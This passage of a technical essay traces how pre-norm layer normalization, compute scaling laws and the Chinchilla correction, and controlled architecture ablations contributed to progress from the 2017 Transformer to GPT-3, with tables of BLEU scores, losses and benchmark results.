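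It isn't clear how quickly pre-norm became the default. The diagram in the 2017 paper shows post-norm, but Raschka writes in *About LayerNorm Variants in the Original Transformer Paper* that the updated official code uses pre-norm by default. A reader disputed this, pointing to a default setting that normalizes after the residual addition, as in the paper. Nguyen and Salazar (2019) noted in *Transformers without Tears* that popular toolkits offered pre-norm but that their standard recipes did not necessarily use it.

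OpenAI kept post-norm for GPT-1 in June 2018. That September, Baevski and Auli trained decoder-only language models with 16 pre-norm blocks and reported in *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* that this order led to "more effective training". GPT-2 also used pre-norm when it came out in February 2019. Its paper doesn't compare the two arrangements, so we have to judge the effect from other people's experiments. The change attracted so little attention that Xiong and colleagues listed GPT-2 among the post-norm models in a paper about where to place layer normalization.

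### Starting GPT-2's residual layers small

Radford and colleagues scaled the initial weights of GPT-2's residual layers by 1/√N, where N is the number of residual layers. This counters the growth of the residual path under pre-norm.

If N counts both sub-layers in each of GPT-2's 48 blocks, it is 96. Suppose again that the first vector has variance 1 and that each sub-layer adds an independent output with variance 1. After 96 additions, the variance is 97. Multiplying each output by 1/√96, or about 0.1, cuts its variance to 1/96, so the 96 outputs together add 1 and the final variance is 2. The final variance is 2 at any depth, because each of the N outputs adds 1/N.

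The vector's growing length doesn't disrupt the sub-layers' computations, since each one normalizes its input. But without the scaling, the sub-layers have very unequal influence. The first contributes half of the variance at the point where its output joins the path, and the last contributes about 1 percent. With the scaling, the first contributes about 1 percent and the last about half a percent, so every sub-layer begins by making only a small change to the vector.

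Xiong and colleagues' smaller gradient bound for pre-norm depends on the residual path growing with depth, and GPT-2's scaled starting weights remove that growth. Their formula therefore gives no reason to expect the gradient in GPT-2's last layer to shrink as the model gets deeper. If pre-norm made GPT-2 easier to train, the more likely reasons are the identity path and each sub-layer's small contribution to the residual path at the start of training.

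OpenAI introduced the scaling and the new position of layer normalization at once, and the GPT-2 paper doesn't separate their effects.

### Translation experiments at different depths

In the clearest early test of depth, Wang and colleagues trained English–German translation systems on 4.5 million sentence pairs and averaged the scores of three runs. Post-norm scored slightly higher than pre-norm with the standard 6-layer encoder, but it failed to train with a 20-layer encoder, while pre-norm reached 28.9 BLEU at that depth.

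Two other groups trained the standard 6-layer model on the same language pair, and Liu and colleagues also tried deeper models. Scores from different groups are not strictly comparable, so the table is best read row by row.

| Experiment | Encoder + decoder layers | Post-norm BLEU | Pre-norm BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 6 + 6 | 27.5 | 27.1 |
| Nguyen and Salazar | 6 + 6 | 27.58 | 26.83 |
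| Liu and colleagues | 6 + 6 | 27.80 | 27.27 |
| Liu and colleagues | 12 + 12 | Failed | 28.26 |
| Liu and colleagues | 18 + 18 | Failed | 28.38 |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 + 6 | Failed | 28.9 |

All three groups found that post-norm scored 0.4 to 0.75 points higher than pre-norm at the original depth. Only pre-norm models trained successfully at greater depths, and they scored higher than the shallower post-norm models.

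Adding depth was also more efficient than adding width. Wang and colleagues' 20-layer pre-norm model had 106 million parameters and scored about the same as their wide "big" Transformer, which had 211 million and took roughly three times as long to train. Pre-norm therefore allowed more efficient scaling in this setting, but performance peaked at around 20 layers, and encoders with more than 30 brought no further gain.

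The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Wang and colleagues used different dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), warm-up and learning rates for their post-norm and pre-norm baselines. They generally trained the deep models at a higher learning rate, which makes post-norm models harder to train. A more careful search might have found settings at which 20 post-norm layers could be trained.

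Nguyen and Salazar showed how much such settings can matter. On a small English–Vietnamese dataset, a 6-layer post-norm model failed with warm-ups of 4,000 and 8,000 steps and reached only 5.76 BLEU with 16,000, while pre-norm scored above 28 every time. When they reduced the spread of the initial attention weights to about 63 percent of its usual value, post-norm scored between 28.2 and 28.6. Even with the smaller weights, post-norm still needed warm-up. Without it, post-norm failed with 5 or 6 layers and reached 18.31 with 4, while pre-norm stayed above 28 at all three depths.

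Pre-norm was also slightly better on average across the five small datasets in their study, by 0.27 BLEU. So its disadvantage at 6 layers is not universal and may depend on the amount of training data.

### A speed-up on BERT

Xiong and colleagues also tested BERT, a Transformer encoder that Google introduced in 2018 and trained largely by having it fill in hidden words, a task closer than translation to what GPT models do. They trained the 12-layer version on about 3.4 billion words from Wikipedia and books. The post-norm model used 10,000 steps of warm-up and a maximum learning rate of 0.0001. The pre-norm model had no warm-up and started at a learning rate of 0.0003, at which post-norm diverged.

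The pre-norm model reached a loss of 1.69 after about 500,000 updates, and post-norm needed about 700,000. (The paper assigns these numbers to the opposite models but then describes a 40 percent speed-up for pre-norm, so the labels are almost certainly swapped.) An update takes about the same compute in either arrangement, so pre-norm's compute-equivalent gain was about 1.4. In the small German–English translation task, pre-norm needed 9 passes through the data to match what post-norm achieved in 15, a gain of about 1.7.

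These figures measure how quickly a model reaches a given loss, not how good it can eventually become. In the translation task, pre-norm and post-norm finished at about the same quality. Part of the speed-up comes from the higher learning rate, but it seems fair to credit that part to pre-norm, since post-norm could not use the higher rate.

If the factor of 1.4 applied to a GPT model, its loss would be about 1.7 percent lower, based on Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of −0.05. That would be useful, but a factor of 1.4 is very small next to the increase in compute between GPT-1 and GPT-3.

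### What pre-norm gives up

Liu and colleagues tested whether post-norm's higher scores at shallow depth were due to chance. They trained small German–English translation models with 15 combinations of learning rate and optimizer setting. Pre-norm trained successfully with all 15, while post-norm diverged with 7. Post-norm scored higher in 7 of the 8 combinations where both trained successfully.

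They explained this with the same quantity that accounts for the instability. In pre-norm, the vector on the residual path grows with depth, so a late sub-layer has little influence on it. This keeps the network stable, because no single sub-layer can disturb the vector much, but it also limits what the late sub-layers can contribute. If a layer leaves the vector nearly unchanged, adding another layer after it is similar to widening it, so the network is effectively shallower than its number of layers suggests.

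*NormFormer* (2021) describes a related weakness in pre-norm language models. Their early layers receive larger gradients than their late ones, roughly the reverse of what Xiong and colleagues measured in post-norm models. Adding three more normalization operations to each layer made the gradients more similar in size. With the same compute, the modified models reached a given perplexity sooner than well-tuned pre-norm models and finished with a lower perplexity.

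Liu and colleagues also tried to get the stability of pre-norm without its cost. Their method, Admin, keeps the post-norm order but multiplies the shortcut by a set of adjustable weights:

xₖ₊₁ = LN(ωₖ × xₖ + F(xₖ))

Before training, Admin runs a small batch of text through the network, measures the variance of each sub-layer's output and sets the weights ωₖ so that the shortcut dominates as much as it would in pre-norm. Training can then change these weights and give the sub-layers more influence. With 18 layers in each stack, Admin scored 29.03 on English–German and pre-norm scored 28.38, while the ordinary post-norm run failed. With a 60-layer encoder and a 12-layer decoder, Admin scored 43.80 on English–French, against 43.10 for pre-norm.

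After training, engineers can fold ω into the other parameters, leaving an ordinary post-norm Transformer. So the 2017 arrangement can work at these depths, and even outperform pre-norm, if the model is initialized well. The apparent flaw in the architecture was therefore partly a problem with how it was trained.

### Post-norm in 2026

Pre-norm became the standard in large language models anyway, but researchers have kept looking for something better. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) describes two compromises: HybridNorm, which alternates pre-norm and post-norm blocks, and Mix-LN, which uses post-norm in the lower layers and pre-norm in the upper ones. Another variant, Peri-LN, leaves the residual path unnormalized but normalizes both the input and the output of each sub-layer.

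Chen and Wei, who work at ByteDance, went further and returned the main normalization to its 2017 position. Their design, KEEL, is:

xₖ₊₁ = LN(αxₖ + F(LN(xₖ)))

The factor α equals the total number of sub-layers. In the earlier example, the post-norm shortcut multiplied the gradient by 1/√2 at every sub-layer. Multiplying the shortcut by α changes this to α/√(α² + 1), which is very close to 1. Over 96 sub-layers, the gradient on the shortcut falls by only half a percent, whereas ordinary post-norm would leave almost none of it.

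KEEL outperformed pre-norm at every depth Chen and Wei tried, from 64 to 1,024 layers. Its largest advantage was 16.5 percent, in mathematics and coding. Chen and Wei count attention and feed-forward sub-layers separately, so their 1,024 layers are 512 blocks, and GPT-3 would have 192 layers by their count. KEEL also trained smoothly at a high learning rate that made pre-norm unstable, the reverse of the situation in 2019.

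KEEL only partly vindicates the 2017 design, because it adds a normalization inside each sub-layer, where pre-norm puts it. Chen and Wei still classify it as post-norm because the shortcut itself carries a normalized vector. They also disagree with Liu and colleagues about the underlying problem, which they attribute to gradients vanishing along the shortcut. The remedies are still similar, since GPT-2's scaled weights, Admin and KEEL all begin training with a shortcut that far outweighs the individual sub-layers.

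### Better predictions or deeper networks?

I think pre-norm mostly made networks easier to train and did little or nothing to make trained networks better. Three groups found that, at the original depth, it slightly lowered translation quality on a large dataset. But it tolerated higher learning rates, needed less tuning and did not fail when the network became deeper.

A more recent experiment also suggests that normalization matters mainly during training. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that every layer normalization can be removed from trained GPT-2 models with some further training. This raised the largest model's loss by only 0.03.

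How much OpenAI needed pre-norm is harder to determine. Post-norm translation models failed at 12 to 20 layers, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 have 48 and 96 blocks. But those depths weren't a fixed limit, since Google successfully trained the largest BERT, with 24 post-norm layers, in 2018. Wang and colleagues also got a 25-layer post-norm encoder to work by feeding each layer a learned combination of all the earlier layers' outputs, and it scored 29.2, almost the same as their best pre-norm system. Without pre-norm, OpenAI would probably have had to find or adopt a similar fix, and nobody can now measure how much time and how many failed runs that would have taken.

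Most of the growth in parameters from GPT-1 to GPT-3 came from width rather than depth. GPT-3 has 8 times as many blocks as GPT-1, but its vectors are 16 times as long, and the number of parameters in a block increases with the square of that length, so width accounts for a factor of 256 and depth for a factor of 8. A model with GPT-1's 12 blocks and GPT-3's width would have had about 22 billion parameters, over 14 times as many as GPT-2, though it would have been unusually shallow and might have predicted less well than a deeper model of the same size.

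## How much did scale grow, and what did scale alone achieve?

After GPT-1, OpenAI changed the network's design little but greatly increased its size and training. The table gives figures for the largest version of each model. Several entries are estimates, and those for GPT-2's training are little better than informed guesses.

| | Transformer (2017) | GPT-1 (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
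|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 213 million | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Text collection | 4.5 million sentence pairs for German, 36 million for French | 7,000 books, about 1 billion tokens (estimate) | 8 million web documents, about 9 billion tokens (estimate) | About 500 billion tokens |
| Training tokens, counting repeats | 15 billion (estimate) | 100 billion (estimate) | 130 billion (rough estimate) | 300 billion |
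| Training tokens per parameter | 70 | 850 | 90 | 1.7 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ (estimate) | 7 × 10¹⁹ (estimate) | 1 × 10²¹ (rough estimate) | 3.15 × 10²³ |

The 2017 model trained for 300,000 steps of about 50,000 tokens each, half of them source text and half translation. The GPT-1 figures are based on 100 passes through its training books, assuming these contained about a billion tokens. GPT-2's paper doesn't report how long training lasted, so the table uses the 131 billion tokens on which Kaplan and colleagues later trained models of up to GPT-2's size (250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens). GPT-2's true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

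"Attention Is All You Need" estimates that training the larger 2017 model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10²³, about 14,000 times as much. This is equivalent to compute doubling every eleven weeks over the 35 months between the two papers.

The two compute figures come from different methods. The 2017 figure corresponds to eight GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that train most neural networks) running for three and a half days at close to their maximum speed, which real programs rarely reach. Since each token passes through only one of the 2017 model's two stacks, the rule of thumb gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion, or about 1 × 10¹⁹. By that estimate, GPT-3 used about 33,000 times as much compute. The difference between the two methods matters less than it seems, because doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3 percent.

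From GPT-1 to GPT-3, the number of parameters grew about 1,500-fold, while the number of tokens processed in training grew only about threefold. OpenAI therefore spent nearly all the additional compute on a larger network. The amount of distinct text grew more than the token count did, because GPT-3's training repeated text far less than GPT-1's.

### From eight GPUs to a cluster

Vaswani and colleagues trained on a single machine, which would have needed about 130 years to train GPT-3 at the same speed. Brown and colleagues used a cluster of newer V100 GPUs that Microsoft provided. GPT-3 was still too large to fit on one GPU, since its weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and a V100 holds at most 32. OpenAI therefore both split each matrix multiplication across several GPUs and put different blocks of the model on different GPUs.

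Larger batches also helped. A batch is the group of tokens that a model processes before each parameter update, and GPUs can work on different parts of a batch at the same time. GPT-3's batches reached 3.2 million tokens, 64 times as many as the 2017 model's. As a result, GPT-3 needed about 100,000 updates, a third as many as the 2017 model, despite processing 20 times as many tokens.

Brown and colleagues did not publish the cost of training GPT-3. A bug had left some test material in the training text, but they decided that retraining the model to fix this would be too expensive.

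### Kaplan's power laws

OpenAI had some evidence that the expense would pay off. In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan and colleagues reported how the loss of GPT-style models depends on scale. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text, and fitted three formulas:

- Parameters: L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
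- Text: L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
- Compute: L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N counts all parameters except those that represent the vocabulary and positions. In the second formula, D is the size of the text collection, which the model trains on repeatedly until it stops improving. C is in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. These are power laws, so multiplying an input by a given factor changes the loss by the same proportion whatever the input's starting value. Ten times the parameters lowers the loss by 16 percent, ten times the text by 20 percent and ten times the compute by 11 percent.

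Each law applies only when no other factor limits the model's performance. A huge network trained on a small text collection soon stops improving, as does a tiny network trained on a huge collection. The compute law also assumes that developers choose the best model size for the amount of compute they have.

With these constants we can estimate how much the growth in compute would improve a fixed design. A GPT-style model trained with the 2017 Transformer's compute, 0.27 petaflop/s-days, should reach a loss of 2.84. With GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, it should reach 1.76, which reduces perplexity from 17 to 6. This suggests that compute alone could have produced a very large improvement, but it doesn't measure historical progress, because the 2017 Transformer was a translation model and was never used for this task.

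The gains extended beyond the kind of text used in training. When Kaplan and colleagues tested the models on books, Wikipedia and general web pages, the loss fell in parallel with the loss on their own test set. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues found similar regularities for images, video and mathematics. Their formula was a power law plus a constant, which is more plausible at very large scales because a pure power law eventually predicts a loss near zero, and no model can predict text perfectly.

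### Deep and narrow or shallow and wide

Kaplan and colleagues also held the number of parameters fixed and varied the network's depth, width, number of attention heads and feed-forward layer size. The loss varied by only a few percent, even when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40. A model with 6 blocks and vectors of length 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of a model with GPT-2's shape, which has 48 blocks and vectors of length 1,600.

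This suggests that OpenAI didn't strictly need the depth that pre-norm made easier to train, since a 6-block GPT-2 would have been nearly as good. But a 3 percent difference in loss is equivalent to a factor of about 1.8 in compute, so even a small gap could be expensive. The finding also may not extend to a 12-block model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Its vectors would need about 35,000 entries, a ratio of about 2,900 entries per block, compared with 715 in the 6-block model.

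The experiment shows that a Transformer's size matters much more than its shape. Kaplan and colleagues call width and depth "architectural details", but changing these proportions leaves the model's operations and their order the same. The result therefore doesn't show how much architecture matters in general, including what would happen with a different activation function or kind of attention. When the same researchers trained an LSTM, which has a different architecture, it fell behind the Transformer on tokens late in a text.

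### Eight sizes of GPT-3

The cleanest test of scale in this period is in the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues trained eight models with the same design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and gave each of them 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text. They found that the best loss for a given amount of compute followed the curve

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

with C again in petaflop/s-days and without the vocabulary parameters. The exponent is almost the same as Kaplan's 0.050, although the new data extended the trend by two orders of magnitude. On this count, the smallest model used 1.77 petaflop/s-days and the largest about 3,620. The curve gives losses of 2.50 and 1.73, a fall of 31 percent.

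The difference between the two models was probably larger. The curve describes efficient training, but 300 billion tokens is far more than a 125-million-parameter model can use efficiently, as *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* points out. Kaplan's law for parameters gives a loss of about 2.87 for a model of that size even with unlimited text, though the two papers measured loss on different text.

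Task results make a 31 percent lower loss easier to picture. Each model in the table received worked examples in its input and no additional training. In LAMBADA, models predict the last word of a passage, which is hard to guess without reading the whole passage. TriviaQA consists of general knowledge questions, which the models had to answer from memory.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | LAMBADA | TriviaQA | Two-digit addition |
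|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 22.0% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 40.4% | 16.3% | 4.1% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 63.2% | 26.5% | 3.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 57.0% | 32.1% | 4.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 78.1% | 42.3% | 8.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 79.1% | 51.6% | 11.9% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 81.3% | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 86.4% | 71.2% | 100.0% |

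TriviaQA scores rise steadily, which fits the idea that a larger network can store more facts. But on addition, the first six models get very few sums right, the seventh gets about half right, and the largest makes no mistakes. This jump was not predictable from the loss. An answer counts only if every digit is correct, so gradual improvement on individual digits may not show in the scores for a long time.

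On LAMBADA, the smallest model scored 42.7 percent and the largest 76.2 without examples in the prompt. Adding examples lowered the smallest model's score by about 20 points and raised the largest model's by about 10. So scale improved both the models' knowledge and their ability to learn from their input. Some LAMBADA passages had appeared in the training text, but excluding them from the test changed the largest model's score by less than half a point.

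Scale did not help on every task. ANLI is a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether one statement follows from another, with three possible answers. On its first part, the smallest model scored 32.1 percent and the largest 36.8 percent, while guessing would score about 33 percent. The largest model correctly reversed the letters of a word less than 1 percent of the time.

### What the smaller models reveal about the other changes

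The smallest of the eight models is about the same size as GPT-1, but it has GPT-3's architecture and was trained on the same text with the same recipe, so it includes nearly everything OpenAI changed in those two years except the number of parameters. It still answered only 7 percent of the trivia questions and 2 percent of the sums correctly. The other changes were therefore not enough to produce GPT-3's abilities in a model of GPT-1's size.

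We can make a similar comparison at GPT-2's size using Natural Questions, a collection of real Google search queries. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, answered about 4 percent correctly. The 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 answered 9.7 percent with examples in its prompt, and the full GPT-3 answered 29.9 percent. Radford and colleagues had also given GPT-2 examples, so the conditions are roughly comparable. On this test, new text and training more than doubled the score at a similar size, and increasing the size tripled it again.

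### Limits of the eight-model test

Every GPT-3 model processed 300 billion tokens, so comparing them can show the effect of larger networks but not of more text. OpenAI also changed some training settings with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the learning rate fell from 0.0006 to 0.00006 and the batch grew from half a million tokens to 3.2 million. The smallest model therefore received about 600,000 updates, roughly six times as many as the largest.

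These differences probably don't explain the results. Larger models generally need lower learning rates and can make use of larger batches, so using the same settings for all eight would have hurt the performance of some. It seems reasonable to treat the adjustments as part of scaling up. But enlarging the smallest model without changing anything else might have produced worse results than OpenAI got.

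A more basic limitation is that all eight models are pre-norm Transformers, so the test measures the benefit of scale for only one good architecture. A less suitable network might have gained much less from the same increase in scale.

### RoBERTa: one network, more training

*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) provides another natural experiment. It kept the architecture of the largest BERT, Google's 2018 encoder, but changed the training. It used larger batches and full-length sequences, with the hidden words picked at random again each time a text came up. It also dropped a secondary task in which BERT had to judge whether two passages belonged together. Later steps added text and longer training. The table shows the results of these steps on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, and MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

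| Model | Text | Sequences processed | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13 GB | 0.26 billion | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| RoBERTa, similar text | 16 GB | 0.8 billion | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| With more text | 160 GB | 0.8 billion | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Trained three times as long | 160 GB | 2.4 billion | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| Trained five times as long | 160 GB | 4 billion | 89.4 | 90.2 |

RoBERTa scored 7.6 points higher than BERT on SQuAD with essentially the same network. It also scored 89.4 to the 88.8 of XLNet, a newer rival with a different training task. Liu and colleagues concluded that their results raise questions about how much architecture and training task matter compared with "more mundane details like dataset size and training time".

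BERT improved a great deal without a new architecture, but the breakdown shows that we can't credit all of the improvement to scale. The first step, which combined a better recipe with three times as many sequences, added 5.5 points. Ten times as much text then added only 0.4 points when the number of updates stayed the same, and training five times as long added another 1.7. In separate tests on a smaller BERT, no change to the masking or the secondary task added more than about a point on SQuAD, while retraining that model with tuned settings and full-length sequences added two.

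The increase in compute is uncertain too. Brown and colleagues estimated that RoBERTa used 8 times as much as BERT, while the published batch sizes and numbers of updates imply about 16 times as much. The additional text was also more varied, so the effects of quantity and variety are confounded, as Liu and colleagues acknowledged.

### How Chinchilla changed the recommended split

RoBERTa showed that a network could be trained for too short a time. Kaplan and colleagues nonetheless advised using most of any new compute to make the model larger. They found that, for compute C, the best number of parameters grows in proportion to C^0.73 and the number of training tokens in proportion to C^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only about 1.9 times as many tokens. Brown and colleagues cited this analysis when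 they chose to train a very large model on relatively few tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice at DeepMind with more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways:

1. They trained each model size for several different lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
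2. They fixed nine compute budgets, tried many model sizes at each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss.
3. They fitted a formula for the loss to all the results.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) estimated in three ways how the best parameter count grows with compute. The exponents were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, well below Kaplan's 0.73, which means model size and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. Ten times the compute calls for roughly three times as many of each. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

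Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla averaged 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher, and scored higher in 51 of the subjects. The two runs also differed in optimizer, numerical precision and the exact mix of text, but the team had predicted the result from their smaller models, which makes it much more convincing.

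GPT-3 scored only 43.9 percent on MMLU, but this is a poor measure of how much a better split between parameters and training tokens would have helped. Gopher trained on the same number of tokens, 300 billion, and had only 1.6 times as many parameters, yet it scored 16 points higher. Something else, quite possibly the choice of text, must have made a large difference.

### Why Kaplan got a different answer

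Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and a model performs best if the rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs. When they measured the loss partway through a run, the learning rate was still high, so the model looked worse than it would have with a schedule set for a shorter run. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters and that the trend bends at larger sizes.

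*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found other causes: the length of the warm-up, the tuning of each model and the compute in the last layer, where the network scores the vocabulary. Kaplan's count left out that layer, an omission that matters mainly in small models. The warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with fewer than 80 million parameters should have finished training before the warm-up ended. The schedule can't be the whole explanation, because a small independent study by Pearce and Song, described in the same paper, obtained Hoffmann's exponent without lowering the learning rate at all.

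The correction has held up well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that others have confirmed that parameters and training tokens should grow at roughly equal rates, though the best ratio of tokens to parameters seems to be lower with high-quality text. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) also found about 20 tokens per parameter to be nearly optimal for GPT-style models on a different public dataset.

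### How inefficient was GPT-3?

GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, far below Chinchilla's ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes such models as too large for their token budgets. By Hoffmann's first two methods, a model of GPT-3's size (175 billion parameters) should train on 3.7 or 4.3 trillion tokens, more than 12 times as many as GPT-3 processed. Of the eight GPT-3 models, only the 13-billion-parameter model was close to the recommended ratio, with 23 tokens per parameter.

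The formula from the third method shows where GPT-3 fell short:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The next term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the last is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. For GPT-3 these two terms are 0.061 and 0.251, so limited training text added about four times as much loss as limited parameters.

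At the best split, adding 1 percent to N and adding 1 percent to D must lower the loss by the same amount, since both cost the same compute. That requires

0.34 × 406.4 / N^0.34 = 0.28 × 410.7 / D^0.28

For GPT-3, the left side (parameters) is 0.021 and the right side (tokens) is 0.070, so spending a little more compute on tokens would have lowered the loss over three times as much as spending it on parameters. The two exponents also determine how the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with the compute budget. If they were equal, the ratio would stay constant, which is why a single figure such as 20 tokens per parameter can work across many model sizes, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the ratio rises by about 25 percent for every tenfold increase in compute.

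We can use the formula to compare GPT-3 with two hypothetical models that follow the 20-to-1 rule:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 2.00 |
| Same compute, better split | 51 billion | 1.02 trillion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1.96 |
| Same loss, better split | 32 billion | 640 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 2.00 |

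A better split of compute between model size and training data would have given OpenAI the same loss for about 40 percent of the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 2.6. The true gain was probably smaller, because this estimate uses DeepMind's third method, which penalizes short training more heavily than the other two. For a model of GPT-3's size, it gives an optimum of 12 trillion tokens. DeepMind also fitted the formula to its own text, so the predicted losses aren't comparable with those Brown and colleagues measured.

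Even at face value, a factor of 2.6 is tiny beside a 14,000-fold increase in compute, though it is larger than the factor of 1.4 that pre-norm gained on BERT. The correction doesn't weaken the case that scale mattered, but it does change which part of scale deserves the credit. GPT-3 is known for its 175 billion parameters, but a model less than a third that size would probably have predicted text better for the same compute. To train that model, OpenAI would have needed about twice as much text as it had collected, or a second pass through the same text.

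## What do architectural changes achieve when scale is held fixed?

To measure the effect of an architectural change, researchers have to change the architecture while keeping the model's size and training fixed, which is the reverse of what OpenAI did with its eight GPT-3 models.

### Fifty-one variants at one size

By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of improvements to the Transformer, but the best-known models used very few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues tried to find out why by rebuilding many of these changes in a single Google codebase.

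Their main results cover 51 variants. Some replace one function, such as the activation or the normalization. Others share parameters between layers, trade width for depth or store the vocabulary more compactly. The most drastic replace attention, for example with convolutions, which mix each token with its neighbours.

The baseline had 12 encoder blocks, 12 decoder blocks and 223 million parameters. It trained on about 34 billion tokens of web text by filling in missing passages. Narang and colleagues trained nearly every variant with the same text, optimizer and learning-rate schedule, and where possible they matched either its parameter count or its number of operations to the baseline's. The table shows a selection of the variants.

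| Variant | Parameters | Operations (trillions) | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (ReLU) | 223 million | 11.1 | 1.838 |
| GELU activation | 223 million | 11.1 | 1.838 |
| RMS normalization | 223 million | 11.1 | 1.821 |
| SwiGLU feed-forward network | 223 million | 11.1 | 1.789 |
| Mixture of experts | 648 million | 11.7 | 1.785 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.1 billion | 11.7 | 1.758 |
| Evolved Transformer | 217 million | 9.9 | 1.863 |
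| Dynamic convolution | 257 million | 11.8 | 2.047 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 million | 40.0 | 2.053 |

Only 15 of the 51 variants finished with a lower loss than the baseline, and only 8 lowered it by more than 1 percent. Five of those eight, including SwiGLU, use a gated feed-forward network, which computes two versions of the widened vector and multiplies them entry by entry, so that one controls how much of the other gets through. The other three have between two and five times as many parameters as the baseline but use only a fraction of them for each token. They are hard to classify as changes in architecture or in scale, because the new architecture makes a larger model practical.

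A model using GELU, the activation function OpenAI adopted for GPT-1, ended with the same loss as one using ReLU, the function GELU replaced. The GELU model scored four points higher on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tests, but slightly lower on translation.

By Kaplan's exponent, matching SwiGLU's 2.7 percent reduction in loss through scale alone would take about 1.7 times the compute. But that exponent comes from a different training task. In later experiments with the same codebase and task as SwiGLU's, tripling the compute per token lowered the loss by 8 percent, which would put the factor at about 1.4. By either estimate, SwiGLU, the best change that added no parameters, helped about as much as pre-norm helped BERT.

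### Why did so many fail?

Narang and colleagues doubted that their tasks or their code were too unusual. One of the Transformer's inventors had created the code. They took the possibility of bugs more seriously, so they asked the developers of 12 techniques to check the implementation. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct.

That left two explanations. The shared settings may have suited the baseline better than the modified models, or the modifications may not help outside the code and tasks in which people developed them. Narang and colleagues favoured the second explanation, and argued that a useful change shouldn't need its own settings.

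Tuning improved the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly, but did not make it competitive. In the first attempt, its loss after 65,536 steps was 2.40, against 2.18 for the baseline. Of 25 other configurations tested, only two had a loss below 2.40. The best reached 2.27, which closed more than half of the gap.

Several of the successful designs, including the Switch Transformer, were developed in the codebase that Narang and colleagues used. This fits both explanations, because people who develop a design in one codebase also tune it there.

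### Do the rankings hold at other sizes?

A comparison at 223 million parameters can't show whether an advantage would last in a larger model. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) tests this by training ten designs at several sizes, in the same codebase and for the same number of steps. The more than 100 models ranged from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The table gives the loss for some of the designs, with the standard Transformer's parameter count at the top of each column.

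| Design | Tiny (16 million) | Base (223 million) | Large (738 million) | XL (2.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Gated feed-forward network | 2.35 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2.37 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |
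| Switch Transformer | 2.01 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.62 |

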